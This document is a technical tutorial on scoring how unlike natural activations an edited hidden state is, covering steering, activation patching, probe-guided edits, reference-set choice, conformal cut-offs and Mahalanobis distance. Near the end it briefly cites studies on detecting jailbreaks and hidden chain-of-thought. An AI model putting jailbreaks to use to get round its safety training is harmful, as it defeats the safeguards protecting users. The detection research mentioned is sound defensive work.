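# Measuring how far edited hidden states lie from a network's natural activations

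## Why an edited activation can be unlike any the network produces

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which transforms a vector of numbers and passes the result to the next. The vector at a given layer for a given input is called an activation, or hidden state. A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate activation at every token position in every layer. These vectors often have thousands of coordinates, and what each direction in their space represents is determined by training rather than by a designer.

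An edit is a deliberate change to an activation while the network is running. Researchers and users make edits to correct a mistaken concept, push the network's behaviour in one direction or test an explanation of how it works. The downstream layers, which process the activation afterwards, were trained on natural activations, the ones the unedited network produces on real inputs. An edit can give these layers a vector unlike any natural activation, and training doesn't guarantee that they will respond in a sensible or informative way. A realism score measures how unlike the edited activation is by comparing it with a reference set, which is a sample of natural activations. A higher score means a less realistic activation. An activation counts as off-distribution, for a stated score and cut-off, when it scores higher than natural activations do.

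### The main kinds of edit

The simplest edit is steering, which adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to the activation before the later layers run. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to compute the vector, which is to take the mean activation over one group of examples and subtract the mean over a contrasting group. A multiplier sets the strength of the edit.

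Activation patching replaces part or all of a model's activation on one input with the corresponding values from another input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, the inserted part carries information about the country. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a related but more elaborate method that learns which subspace to patch so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

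A probe-guided edit uses a concept probe, a small model trained to predict a human-named attribute from an activation. The editor searches for a new activation for which the probe predicts the value the user wants.

### The probe-guided edit in full

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed this last kind of edit with medicine in mind. A doctor using a chest X-ray classifier enters a finding, such as a fracture, and the network revises its prediction. The procedure cuts the network at an intermediate layer. The part before the cut, $h$, turns the input $x$ into an activation $z = h(x)$, and the part after it, $g$, turns $z$ into a prediction. The procedure then takes three steps.

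1. Using a small set of examples with concept labels, train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from $z$.
2. Given the wanted concept values $c'$, find the edited activation $z'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{c}\big(q(z'),\,c'\big) + d(z, z').$$

3. Pass $z'$ to $g$ and read off the new prediction.

The first term, the probe loss, penalises differences between the probe's output on $z'$ and what the user asked for. The second is the distance between the edited and original activations, measured as Euclidean distance in the main experiments. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms.

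The only natural activation in this objective is the one the edit started from, and the term $d$ keeps $z'$ near it. A step of length 2 gives the same $d$ whether it leads to a region with many natural activations or to one with none. A small $d$ therefore limits the size of an edit but doesn't show that the result is realistic.

Laguna and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$, from 0.2 to 3.2, on synthetic tabular data and a set of animal photographs. At each setting, they supplied the true concept values and measured how much the predictions improved. The improvement was larger at higher $\lambda$. For the synthetic data, they also plotted the original and edited activations along their first two principal components, the two directions in which the plotted activations vary most. At $\lambda = 0.2$, most edited points stayed within the cloud of original points, but at $\lambda = 0.4$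 many lay outside it. The main experiments used 0.8, twice the setting at which the plot already shows a clear shift. The researchers describe 0.8 as an average case that they did not tune.

The edited layer in that network has 256 units, so a point can sit in the middle of one of these two-component plots and still lie far from the natural activations along a direction the plot omits. The plot at 0.2 therefore doesn't establish that the edited activations are realistic. Predictions kept improving at settings beyond the one where points left the cloud, so departing from the natural activations did not spoil the output on this benchmark. However, better predictions alone don't show whether the network reached them by its usual computation.

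On the chest X-rays, however, probe-guided edits did not improve the predictions of a network without special fine-tuning. Laguna and colleagues suggest that such a network may not rely strongly on the annotated findings. This is plausible, but the same result could occur if the edits produced activations to which the downstream layers respond erratically, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The choice of distance $d$ also mattered. With cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores length, edits to the untuned network worked visibly less well on the synthetic data and slightly worsened its predictions on the animal photographs. The researchers advise anyone who wants plausible edited activations to tune $\lambda$, which requires a way to measure plausibility.

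### A running example with two concepts

A toy case makes the problem concrete enough to calculate with. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, each carrying one concept. Across natural activations each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The two concepts therefore rise and fall together on nearly all real inputs, and the natural activations form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. Take an input whose activation is $(-1, -1)$, with both concepts low, and edit it in three ways:

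- **A = (1, 1)** raises both concepts to an ordinary level.
- **B = (1, −1)** raises the first concept and holds the second where it was.
- **C = (5, 5)** raises both together and much too far, as adding the steering vector $(1, 1)$ at strength 6 would do.

The Euclidean distance $d$ from the starting point is 2.0 for B, 2.8 for A and 8.5 for C, so B is the smallest edit by this measure. B is also very unlike a natural activation. If the cloud is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), natural activations with a first coordinate of 1 have second coordinates averaging 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and B's second coordinate is more than four of those standard deviations below that average. Neither of B's coordinates is unusual alone, since 1 and −1 are each one standard deviation from the mean. Distance from the centre of the cloud does not separate A from B either, since both are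 1.4 away. C's coordinates agree with each other as natural ones do, but each is five standard deviations from the mean.

The probe-guided procedure can produce both kinds of unnatural activation. In the default strategy of Laguna and colleagues, the user supplies true values for a random subset of the concepts, and the rest keep the values that the network's activation already implied. If the user corrects only one of two correlated concepts, the target $c'$ is itself an unnatural combination, so a faithful edit moves the activation towards B. A large $\lambda$ pushes it towards C. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no concepts, the penalty keeps shrinking as the probe grows more confident, and only $d$ stops the activation from moving further.

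Something like B can be made in real language models too. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) shuffled each coordinate independently among a sample of natural activations. This preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but destroys the relations between coordinates. They then measured how much the next layers lengthened or shortened each vector. Natural activations generally grow through the layers, while the shuffled ones tended to shrink at many layers, and a simple threshold on growth separated the two groups well. Growth also distinguished natural activations from random vectors drawn to match their mean and all the pairwise covariances, so natural activations evidently have structure beyond their correlations. On this harder comparison, the AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a random positive case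 above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing) was between 0.965 and 0.997 at the best layer of each of the three models tested.

### Why patching and steering leave the natural region

A coordinate patch can also produce B. Replacing the second coordinate of the natural activation $(1, 1)$ with that of the natural activation $(-1, -1)$ gives $(1, -1)$, which is not a natural activation.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such divergence is close to unavoidable. In its simplest case, the coordinates are uncorrelated and the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Take two of these activations, displaced from the centre by $u = (u_1, u_2)$ and $v = (v_1, v_2)$. A patch that keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other lands at displacement $(u_1, v_2)$, whose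 distance from the centre is $\sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$. If $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, both activations are on the edge of the disc, but the patched point is displaced by $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is $r\sqrt{2}$, about 41 per cent more than the radius.

That is the worst case. The proof shows that patching is not safe for every pair, but many pairs do no harm. For two points chosen independently and uniformly from the disc, a short integration gives a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} - 4/\pi^2$, or roughly one in ten, that the patch ends outside.

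In any number of dimensions, if no coordinate patch can leave a region, the region must contain every combination of the coordinate values found in it, because a sequence of patches can assemble any such combination one coordinate at a time. Among convex shapes (those containing the straight line between any two of their points), only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property, so a patch can leave a ball or the tilted ellipse of the running example. DAS swaps coordinates along a learned set of axes, so the same requirement applies along those axes. Grant and colleagues also observed edited activations departing from natural ones in tests of DAS, mean-difference vectors and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an activation from a few active features out of a large dictionary.

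Steering in a straight line can move an activation away from the natural ones when those follow a curve. Many researchers picture natural activations as lying near a manifold, a thin and possibly curved region of activation space. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and found the seven averages arranged in order around a loop. A straight line between days on opposite sides of the loop passes through the interior, where the natural activations for this task do not lie. When the researchers moved the activation along such a line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the midpoint, the probability on unrelated tokens sometimes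 exceeded that of any single concept across their tasks. When they moved the activation along the fitted loop instead, probability shifted through the days in order. An activation in the middle of the loop is near the average of all the days, so its distance from the mean would not show that it is unnatural.

The strength of an edit can also make an activation less like a natural one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes two settings in which effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change between the same conditions.

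### Why exact reachability is the wrong test

Under the strictest definition, an edited activation is realistic only if some real prompt produces it exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that steered activations almost surely fail this test. (A mapping is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space.) Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many of them, and a model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many. Each prompt yields one activation per position and layer. The reachable activations are therefore scattered points in a continuous space, and no prompt produces the points between them.

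A steering vector is computed from the model's own activations, so it might conceivably connect two of them exactly, even though they are scattered points. The proof treats the squared gap between a steered activation and another prompt's natural activation as a function of the model's weights. For transformers (the standard architecture of language models) with suitably smooth components, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the gap is positive, so the second case holds. The argument covers random vectors and, under mild conditions on the example prompts, difference-of-means vectors. Even a vector built to force a match at one token position almost surely fails to produce one at the next.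 "Almost surely" here refers to the random draw of the initial weights, and the proof uses an earlier result to show that the property still holds after training.

Their experiments on three small open models are consistent with the theorem. An algorithm that tries every vocabulary token at each position recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but found no match for even the first token when given steered activations. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and running the model on it gave the unsteered reply. The search considered only prompts of the original length. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round, but a test on a model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

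The theorem is a strong result about what users can bring about by typing, but it can't separate damaging edits from harmless ones. It holds at any nonzero steering strength, so a steered activation is unreachable whether the edit is too small to change a single word of output or large enough to reduce the text to gibberish. A test that returns "unreachable" for every steered activation has an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting damage.

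There is also some reason to think that a network can tolerate small departures. Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations at various layers and tracked them through later layers. The rates at which these vectors grew in length gradually approached those of natural activations, which the researchers interpreted as later layers drawing stray vectors back towards natural regions. Growth in length is indirect evidence of this, and a vector drawn back to a natural region may not arrive at the right one. Still, the interpretation fits the common experience that moderately steered models go on writing coherent text. Grant and colleagues distinguish departures that have no effect on later layers from those that trigger computation absent on natural inputs.

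A graded score suits this situation better than exact matching. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that an activation's validity is high near the manifold and falls steadily as stronger steering moves it away. Whether real networks degrade this smoothly has to be measured. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close steered activations are to those produced by natural prompts. Unlike exact matching, measuring closeness requires choosing which natural activations to compare with and how to measure the distance to them.

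## Choosing the natural activations to compare with, and the cut-off

Whether an edited activation looks unusual depends on the reference set it is compared with. For example, a vector steered towards legal language may be common among the activations a model produces on contracts but absent from those it produces on nursery rhymes. A realism score therefore means little unless its user states which inputs, layer and token position the reference activations came from, whether those activations share the concept values the edit aims at, and the cut-off above which a score counts as unusual.

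### Which inputs

Activations on the network's own training data are the most direct reference, since the downstream layers learned to process them. Outside researchers rarely have a large language model's training data, so they substitute broad web text. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, collected activations on one billion tokens of FineWeb, a public web corpus, to model what two Llama models normally produce. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, instead used only prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour they want to steer towards.

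A broad reference set tests whether the network produces anything similar to the edited state on any text, and a narrow one tests whether it does so on a particular task. For a claim about how a network solves one task, that task's inputs are usually the better choice. For monitoring a deployed chatbot, a sample of its real conversations is better than web text or a benchmark.

Task prompts often come from templates, which make the reference set much narrower than its size suggests. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested edits on prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model should continue with "he" or "she". Its 20 noun pairs, 20 locations and 12 verbs allow 4,800 prompt pairs, or 9,600 prompts. But in these left-to-right models, the activation at "king" depends only on the text up to that word. If every prompt opens with "The" and the noun, as this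 one does, the 9,600 prompts yield only 40 different activations at that position. Compared with those 40, the unedited activation at "king" in "Yesterday the old king" would probably look off-distribution.

Templates can also make a score too lenient. If a researcher patches in a whole activation from another benchmark prompt, and the reference set includes that prompt, the distance to the nearest natural activation is exactly zero. Liu and Chen acknowledge that they estimated natural ranges on the same templated prompts they edited, and that a held-out natural distribution would be stricter. A reference set of varied sentences that express the same concepts, separate from the sentences to be edited, would address both problems.

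### Layer, position and oversized activations

The reference activations should come from the layer where the edit happens, because the scale and meaning of the coordinates change from layer to layer. Their position in the text matters almost as much, because language models produce massive activations at a few positions, where a handful of coordinates exceed their usual size by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each vocabulary item at the start of the text in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98 per cent of the items produced a massive activation. Full stops and line breaks can produce them too. In Llama 2 7B they appear after the fourth of 64 processing blocks and persist until the 62nd, so they are present in nearly every layer that anyone would edit. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large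 Language Models* (2026) also reports them at the first word and first full stop of an eight-token example, in models that replace much of the usual attention mechanism with one that needs less computation.

A few such vectors can badly distort a reference set. Suppose each document has 500 tokens, and its first activation lies 100 times as far from the centre as a typical one, in the same direction for every document. These first activations make up 0.2 per cent of the set but contribute about 95 per cent of its total variance. The standard deviation along their direction is then about 4.5 times the typical distance from the centre. An edit could move an ordinary activation that far along this direction, and the shift would measure only one standard deviation.

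Real models can be worse than this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first position reduced that share from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7 per cent. Luo and colleagues likewise left out the special token that marks the beginning of a text. The Qwen result shows that this precaution isn't always enough, so it is worth recomputing the variance share afterwards and removing any remaining activations of extreme length. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations are nearly identical across inputs once the model has normalised them, so leaving them out loses little information about content. An edit at a position with massive activations needs its own reference set.

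Short prompts can also push the cut-off too high. In a six-token prompt, one activation in six comes from the first token. If a researcher pools all positions and the score ranks the first token's massive activations highest, the 95th percentile falls among them, and no ordinary edit will exceed it.

Vogels and colleagues took their reference activations from the last token of the prompt. They avoided the first token of an answer because activations there may be distributed differently from those of prompt tokens. But their method uses this reference at every position it steers, including positions where activations may differ in the same way.

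### All natural activations, or only those with the intended concepts

Suppose the cloud in the running example has the same means, variances and correlation but consists of two equally common round clusters. Inputs with both concepts high cluster around $(0.95, 0.95)$, and those with both low around $(-0.95, -0.95)$. Within each cluster, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.32. The aim is to move an activation from the low cluster to the high one.

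An edit that does nothing leaves the activation at, say, $(-0.95, -0.95)$. This is a natural activation, so no comparison with all natural activations can show it to be unnatural. Comparing it with the high cluster alone shows that each of its coordinates is six standard deviations too low. A half-strength edit moves the activation to $(0, 0)$, the mean of all natural activations. It therefore looks perfectly typical on a score based on distance from the overall mean, even though each of its coordinates is three standard deviations from the centre of either cluster.

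Grant and colleagues call an edit intended to produce class $K$ divergent if the resulting activation lies outside the region where natural activations of class $K$ occur. Liu and Chen instead compare the edited activation with activations from natural runs of the class that the network *outputs* after the edit. The two definitions agree when the edit succeeds. When it fails, an activation that stayed in its original class can pass the second test and fail the first, so a report of class-conditional scores has to state which class it used.

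Within the chosen class, Liu and Chen record a natural range for each downstream unit, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile of its values. Ranges for single units cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as edit B. They built such cases by spreading an artificial signal over 128 units and clipping each unit's value to its natural range.

Conditioning on the target also helps with the opposite mistake, in which a real activation looks false because it is rare. Suppose B is realistic because one real input in 1,000 has the first concept high and the second low, and produces an activation near B. A random reference set of 1,000 activations has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such case. Restricting the set to inputs with the first concept high hardly helps, since only about one in 500 of those produces an activation near B. A set that matches both concept values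 would contain activations near B, but gathering 100 of them by random sampling would take about 100,000 inputs. With ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 combinations to cover.

This matters for the medical edits that Laguna and colleagues had in mind, because a doctor might want to correct the network when a scan shows one finding without its usual companion. The remedy is to find or write inputs with the rare combination. Until then, a high score could mean either that the network never produces the combination or that the sample happened to miss it.

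### Matched targets and their averages

Grant and colleagues go further and give each edited activation its own target, which they call a counterfactual latent vector. Suppose an edit should set one variable to $u$ while another stays at $w$. They collect $m$ natural activations from inputs that really have the values $u$ and $w$, and average them:

$$h_{\mathrm{CL}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h^{(x_i)}.$$

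The distance from the edited activation to $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ measures how far the edit missed its target. It can also be used for training. On a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained DAS to approach these targets instead of using the network's output as the training signal. The earth mover's distance, roughly how far one sample must move to become the other, fell from 0.032 to 0.007 along the two relevant dimensions, and the edits still changed the output as intended over 99 per cent of the time.

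In a language-model task with continuous values, few inputs in the dataset had exactly the right combination of values, so the researchers generated a new token sequence to match each edit.

An average of natural activations also need not be natural. A toy network that Grant and colleagues built for another purpose provides an example. Its two natural activations for class A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, with average $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. Three units read the activation $h$, computing

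$$\max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\quad \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5),\quad \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

and the network answers A if their sum is positive. The natural activations give sums of 0.25 and 0.5. The average gives 0 in all three units, so the network doesn't recognise the average of its own class-A activations as class A. The exact midpoint is the only mixture of the two that fails completely, but mixtures close to it give only a weak A.

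Averages also lie too close to the centre of the natural activations. If natural activations with the same concept values vary independently by one unit in each of 4,096 coordinates, each lies about 64 units from their true mean, while an average of 100 of them lies about 6.4 units from it. An edited activation exactly at its matched target would therefore be far closer to the true mean than any natural activation. An edited activation's distance from the target is best judged against the distances of natural activations that have the same values but were left out of the average.

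### Sample size, centring and scaling

A set of $n$ activations varies in at most $n - 1$ directions around its mean. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a set of 400 activations therefore does not vary in more than 3,600 directions. An edit in one of those directions looks unlike anything in the set, but so does nearly any new natural activation.

Comparing natural activations with other natural activations shows how much of a score comes from limited sampling. Grant and colleagues include this baseline, which is important because their language-model comparisons use only hundreds or a few thousand vectors. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples, between real activations used for training and held-out ones. With unlimited data, the distance would be zero. With 50,000 activations, it was 0.22 for a model with 2,048 coordinates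 and 2.60 for one with 4,096. The models differ in other ways, so dimension may not explain the whole gap, but a distance of 2 would be far above the baseline for the first model and below it for the second. Luo and colleagues took one token per document. Neighbouring tokens share context, so 50,000 tokens from a few documents would contain much less independent information.

Vogels and colleagues first project activations onto their leading principal components to reduce the dimension. They argue that distances become less informative in high-dimensional spaces and that estimating a density there takes too many samples. However, an edit along a discarded direction then has no effect on the score.

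Centring subtracts the reference mean, which matters especially for cosine similarity because it compares directions. If all activations share a mean of length 10 and differ from it by unrelated vectors of length 1, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.99, and the differences between them barely change it. Scaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation so that coordinates with large values don't dominate. It doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, so it doesn't help expose an edit like B. Both the mean and the scale should come from natural activations alone, since including the edited ones would widen the scale and make them look less extreme.

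Whether to normalise length as well is harder to decide. Most current language models divide an activation by its length before passing it to each layer, which suggests that direction matters most. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths did. They report exceptions in the deep layers of models with an older type of normalisation and in features for sentiment.

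Their test also swapped only lengths that occur naturally. Normalising the running example makes A, at $(1, 1)$, and C, at $(5, 5)$, identical, so the score can't detect oversteering. Length can still affect the computation, because each layer adds its output to the unnormalised activation. If that activation is five times too long, the next layer's output has about a fifth of its usual relative weight. Scoring direction and length separately makes it possible to detect departures in either.

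### From a score to a cut-off

A raw distance, such as 37, is only meaningful when compared with the distances of natural activations. Conformal calibration makes this comparison without assuming that the distribution has a particular shape. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the standard version, which can be adapted to activations.

1. Divide the natural inputs, by whole document, into a fitting set, a calibration set and a test set.
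2. Use the fitting set for everything the score has to learn, such as the mean, the scale and the principal components.
3. With the score now fixed, apply it to the $n$ calibration activations.
4. Score the edited activation and count the calibration scores that are at least as high. If there are $r$ of them, the empirical p-value is

$$p = \frac{r + 1}{n + 1}.$$

5. Apply the chosen cut-off to the test set, and check that it flags about the expected share of natural activations.

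Suppose there are 199 calibration activations and four of them score at least as high as the edited one. Then $p = (4 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.025$, where the added 1 counts the edited activation itself and prevents a p-value of zero. A 5 per cent cut-off flags this edit, as it would any activation that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. If the edited activation were natural, it would be equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it would be in the top ten 5 per cent of the time.

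The fitting and calibration sets must be separate because a score tends to be lower on the data used to fit it than on new data. The extreme case is distance to the nearest stored activation, which is zero for every stored activation. A percentile taken over the stored set would therefore put the cut-off at zero and flag every new natural activation. Outliers in the calibration set also cause errors. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that they usually raise p-values, so real outliers are missed. If the contaminating points score lower than normal ones, false alarms can increase instead.

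The precision of the false-alarm rate depends on the size of the calibration set. The bounds in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) imply that, for scores without ties, a nominal 5 per cent cut-off based on 50 calibration points flags between 3.9 and 5 per cent of natural points. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that this guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. A researcher usually collects one set and reuses it, and the actual rate depends on that set. With 199 calibration points, the rate varies around 5 per cent with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. With 9,999, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 percentage points.

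P-values are better for setting a cut-off than for ranking edits. Once an activation scores above all $n$ calibration activations, its p-value stays at $1/(n+1)$ however much further it moves, so steering at twice the strength may give the same p-value. Reports should therefore include the raw score as well.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new activation, without the edit, with any calibration activation would leave their joint distribution unchanged. A small p-value may therefore reflect a different kind of prompt or token position instead of the edit. Scoring the same activation before the edit is a quick check for this, though it doesn't control for the size of the edit. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a correction for known differences in inputs, which gives more weight to calibration points that resemble the new data. It works only where the two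 kinds of data overlap, so reweighting templated prompts can't make them a substitute for ordinary text.

### Testing thousands of positions

Vogels and colleagues treat an activation as in-distribution if its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations, is below the 95th percentile. Even when no activations have been edited, a correctly calibrated cut-off at this level flags about 100 positions in a 2,000-token text. If the positions were independent, a 100-token reply would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one flag. Reporting that some steered activations were off-distribution is therefore uninformative unless the flagged share clearly exceeds the share in an unedited run.

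The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend for testing many points at once, limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged points. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and flags the first $k$ points. The procedure needs a large calibration set to flag small numbers of points. With 199 calibration activations, no p-value can be below 0.005, so across 2,000 positions the procedure flags either nothing or at least 200 of them. With 9,999, it can flag as few as four.

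A researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports the most striking one needs a stronger guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the proportion of false alarms that hold for all cut-offs at once, so they stay valid when the cut-off is chosen afterwards.

These results apply to independently sampled points, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. A simple solution is to score each text by its highest-scoring token, then rank the edited text against natural texts of similar length. A 5 per cent cut-off then flags about one natural text in 20, however strongly the tokens within each text are related. However, this test doesn't measure how many positions the edit disturbed, and it can miss a mild departure spread over the whole text.

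## Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation lies from the mean of the reference set, taking account of how much natural activations vary in each direction. A step along a direction of wide variation adds little to the distance, while an equally long step along a direction of narrow variation adds a lot. The squared distance is

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

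where $x$ is the activation to score, $\mu$ is the reference mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair.

### Euclidean distance after whitening

The formula gives ordinary Euclidean distance after a change of coordinates called whitening. Write $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the variances $\lambda_i$ along them. Whitening expresses $x-\mu$ in terms of the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

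$$y = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x-\mu).$$

In these coordinates natural activations have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The squared length of $y$ is

$$\lVert y\rVert^2 = (x-\mu)^\top U\Lambda^{-1}U^\top(x-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i^\top (x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i} = d^2.$$

Each principal component therefore contributes the square of the number of standard deviations by which the activation departs from the mean along it.

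In the running example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it, which gives these scores:

| Activation | Euclidean distance from the mean | Whitened coordinates | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1.03, 0) | 1.05 |
| B = (1, −1) | 1.41 | (0, 4.47) | 20 |
| C = (5, 5) | 7.07 | (5.13, 0) | 26.3 |

If the natural activations are Gaussian, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 95 per cent of them score below 5.99. A scores below this cut-off, and B and C score above it. Without the correlation, A and B would both score 2.

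For a Gaussian distribution, $-d^2/2$ is also the log-density up to a constant. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) bases a proof about steering vectors on the slightly weaker assumption that activations at the same Mahalanobis distance have the same density.

### Dilution in thousands of dimensions

Because $d^2$ sums over all components, it can miss a large shift in one of them when there are thousands. For $D$ Gaussian dimensions, $d^2$ has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$, so with 4,096 dimensions, natural activations have a mean score of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. An edit that shifts an activation by ten standard deviations along one principal component would be obvious from that component alone. But it adds only about 100 to $d^2$, or 1.1 standard deviations of the score, and a cut-off at the 95th percentile of natural scores detects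 only about 30 per cent of such edits.

In a 50-dimensional subspace that contains the shifted component, natural scores have mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The same edit adds about 100, which is now ten standard deviations, so nearly every edited state exceeds the cut-off.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this dilution in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. Two natural classes differed only in the first dimension, and the unnatural points lay eight standard deviations beyond the nearest class mean in that dimension. The first coordinate separated natural from unnatural points, but the full distance had an AUROC of only 0.83. The arithmetic above predicts this figure, since the shift adds 64 to a score whose standard deviation is about 45.

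A smaller subspace helps only if it contains the shift. If a shift of the same whitened length points in a random direction, 50 of the 4,096 dimensions capture about 1.2 per cent of its squared length. The shift then adds 1.2 to a score with standard deviation 10, so it is harder to detect than in the full space.

Scoring the same activation before and after the edit removes most of the background variation. For the ten-standard-deviation shift, $d^2$ changes by $100 + 20z$, where $z$ is the activation's original whitened coordinate, so the change is usually between 60 and 140. This shows that the edit was large relative to natural variation, but not that the result lies outside the natural range, because an edit could carry an activation from one edge of the cloud to the other.

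Dilution also makes fixed cut-offs unreliable. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which grade a language model's answers. By default, the library flags a patched activation when the unsquared distance $d$ exceeds 2. If natural activations are Gaussian, about 5 per cent exceed this cut-off in one dimension and about 95 per cent in ten. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical natural activation has $d \approx 64$. The library labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect on the output is large enough. When nearly every activation is flagged, this label depends almost entirely on the size of the effect, not on how realistic the activation is.

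### Estimating and inverting the covariance

With fewer reference activations than coordinates, the covariance matrix is singular and has no inverse. With somewhat more activations, it can be inverted, but the inverse is inaccurate. For example, with 8,192 Gaussian activations in 4,096 dimensions, the activations used for fitting have an average $d^2$ of about 4,096, while new natural activations average about 8,200. The fitted matrix underestimates the variance in some directions by chance, so its inverse exaggerates departures in those directions. A chi-squared cut-off would then flag essentially every new natural activation.

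The usual solution is to collect more activations, which need not take much time or memory. *MidSteer* (2026) reports estimating covariances from 50,000 samples in under 30 minutes for a language model with 14 billion parameters. Its algorithm updates a running mean and covariance, so it doesn't have to store the activations.

When more data are not available, shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a mixture

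$$\hat\Sigma_\rho = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{D}\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the fraction in front of it is the average variance. This raises the smallest variances and makes the matrix invertible. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates a suitable $\rho$ from the data. At $\rho = 1$ all directions count equally, and Mahalanobis distance becomes a rescaled Euclidean distance.

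Strong shrinkage can therefore remove the advantage of Mahalanobis distance. At $\rho = 0.5$ in the running example, B's score drops from 20 to 3.6. The 95 per cent cut-off, recalculated for the new score, is above 5, so B passes. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares model behaviour using six features and 150 observations per group, provides a real example of heavy shrinkage. In one comparison the Ledoit–Wolf estimate of $\rho$ was 0.79, and switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance changed the final measure only from −0.149 to −0.147. Anyone reporting a shrunken distance should also give $\rho$.

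A simpler repair adds a small constant to every variance, such as the $10^{-5}$ used in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026). This guarantees an inverse, but if the constant is far below the meaningful variances, the inverse gives very large weight to directions that contain little except noise. A deviation of 0.01 along a direction with variance $10^{-5}$ adds 10 to $d^2$. *SCARCE* (2026) reports this problem in an attempt to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, by their distance from the centre of known failures. The added constant dominated the variance in 56 of the 64 dimensions. The distance barely separated the groups, with mean differences between −0.14 and 0.19 standard deviations across five turns of conversation.

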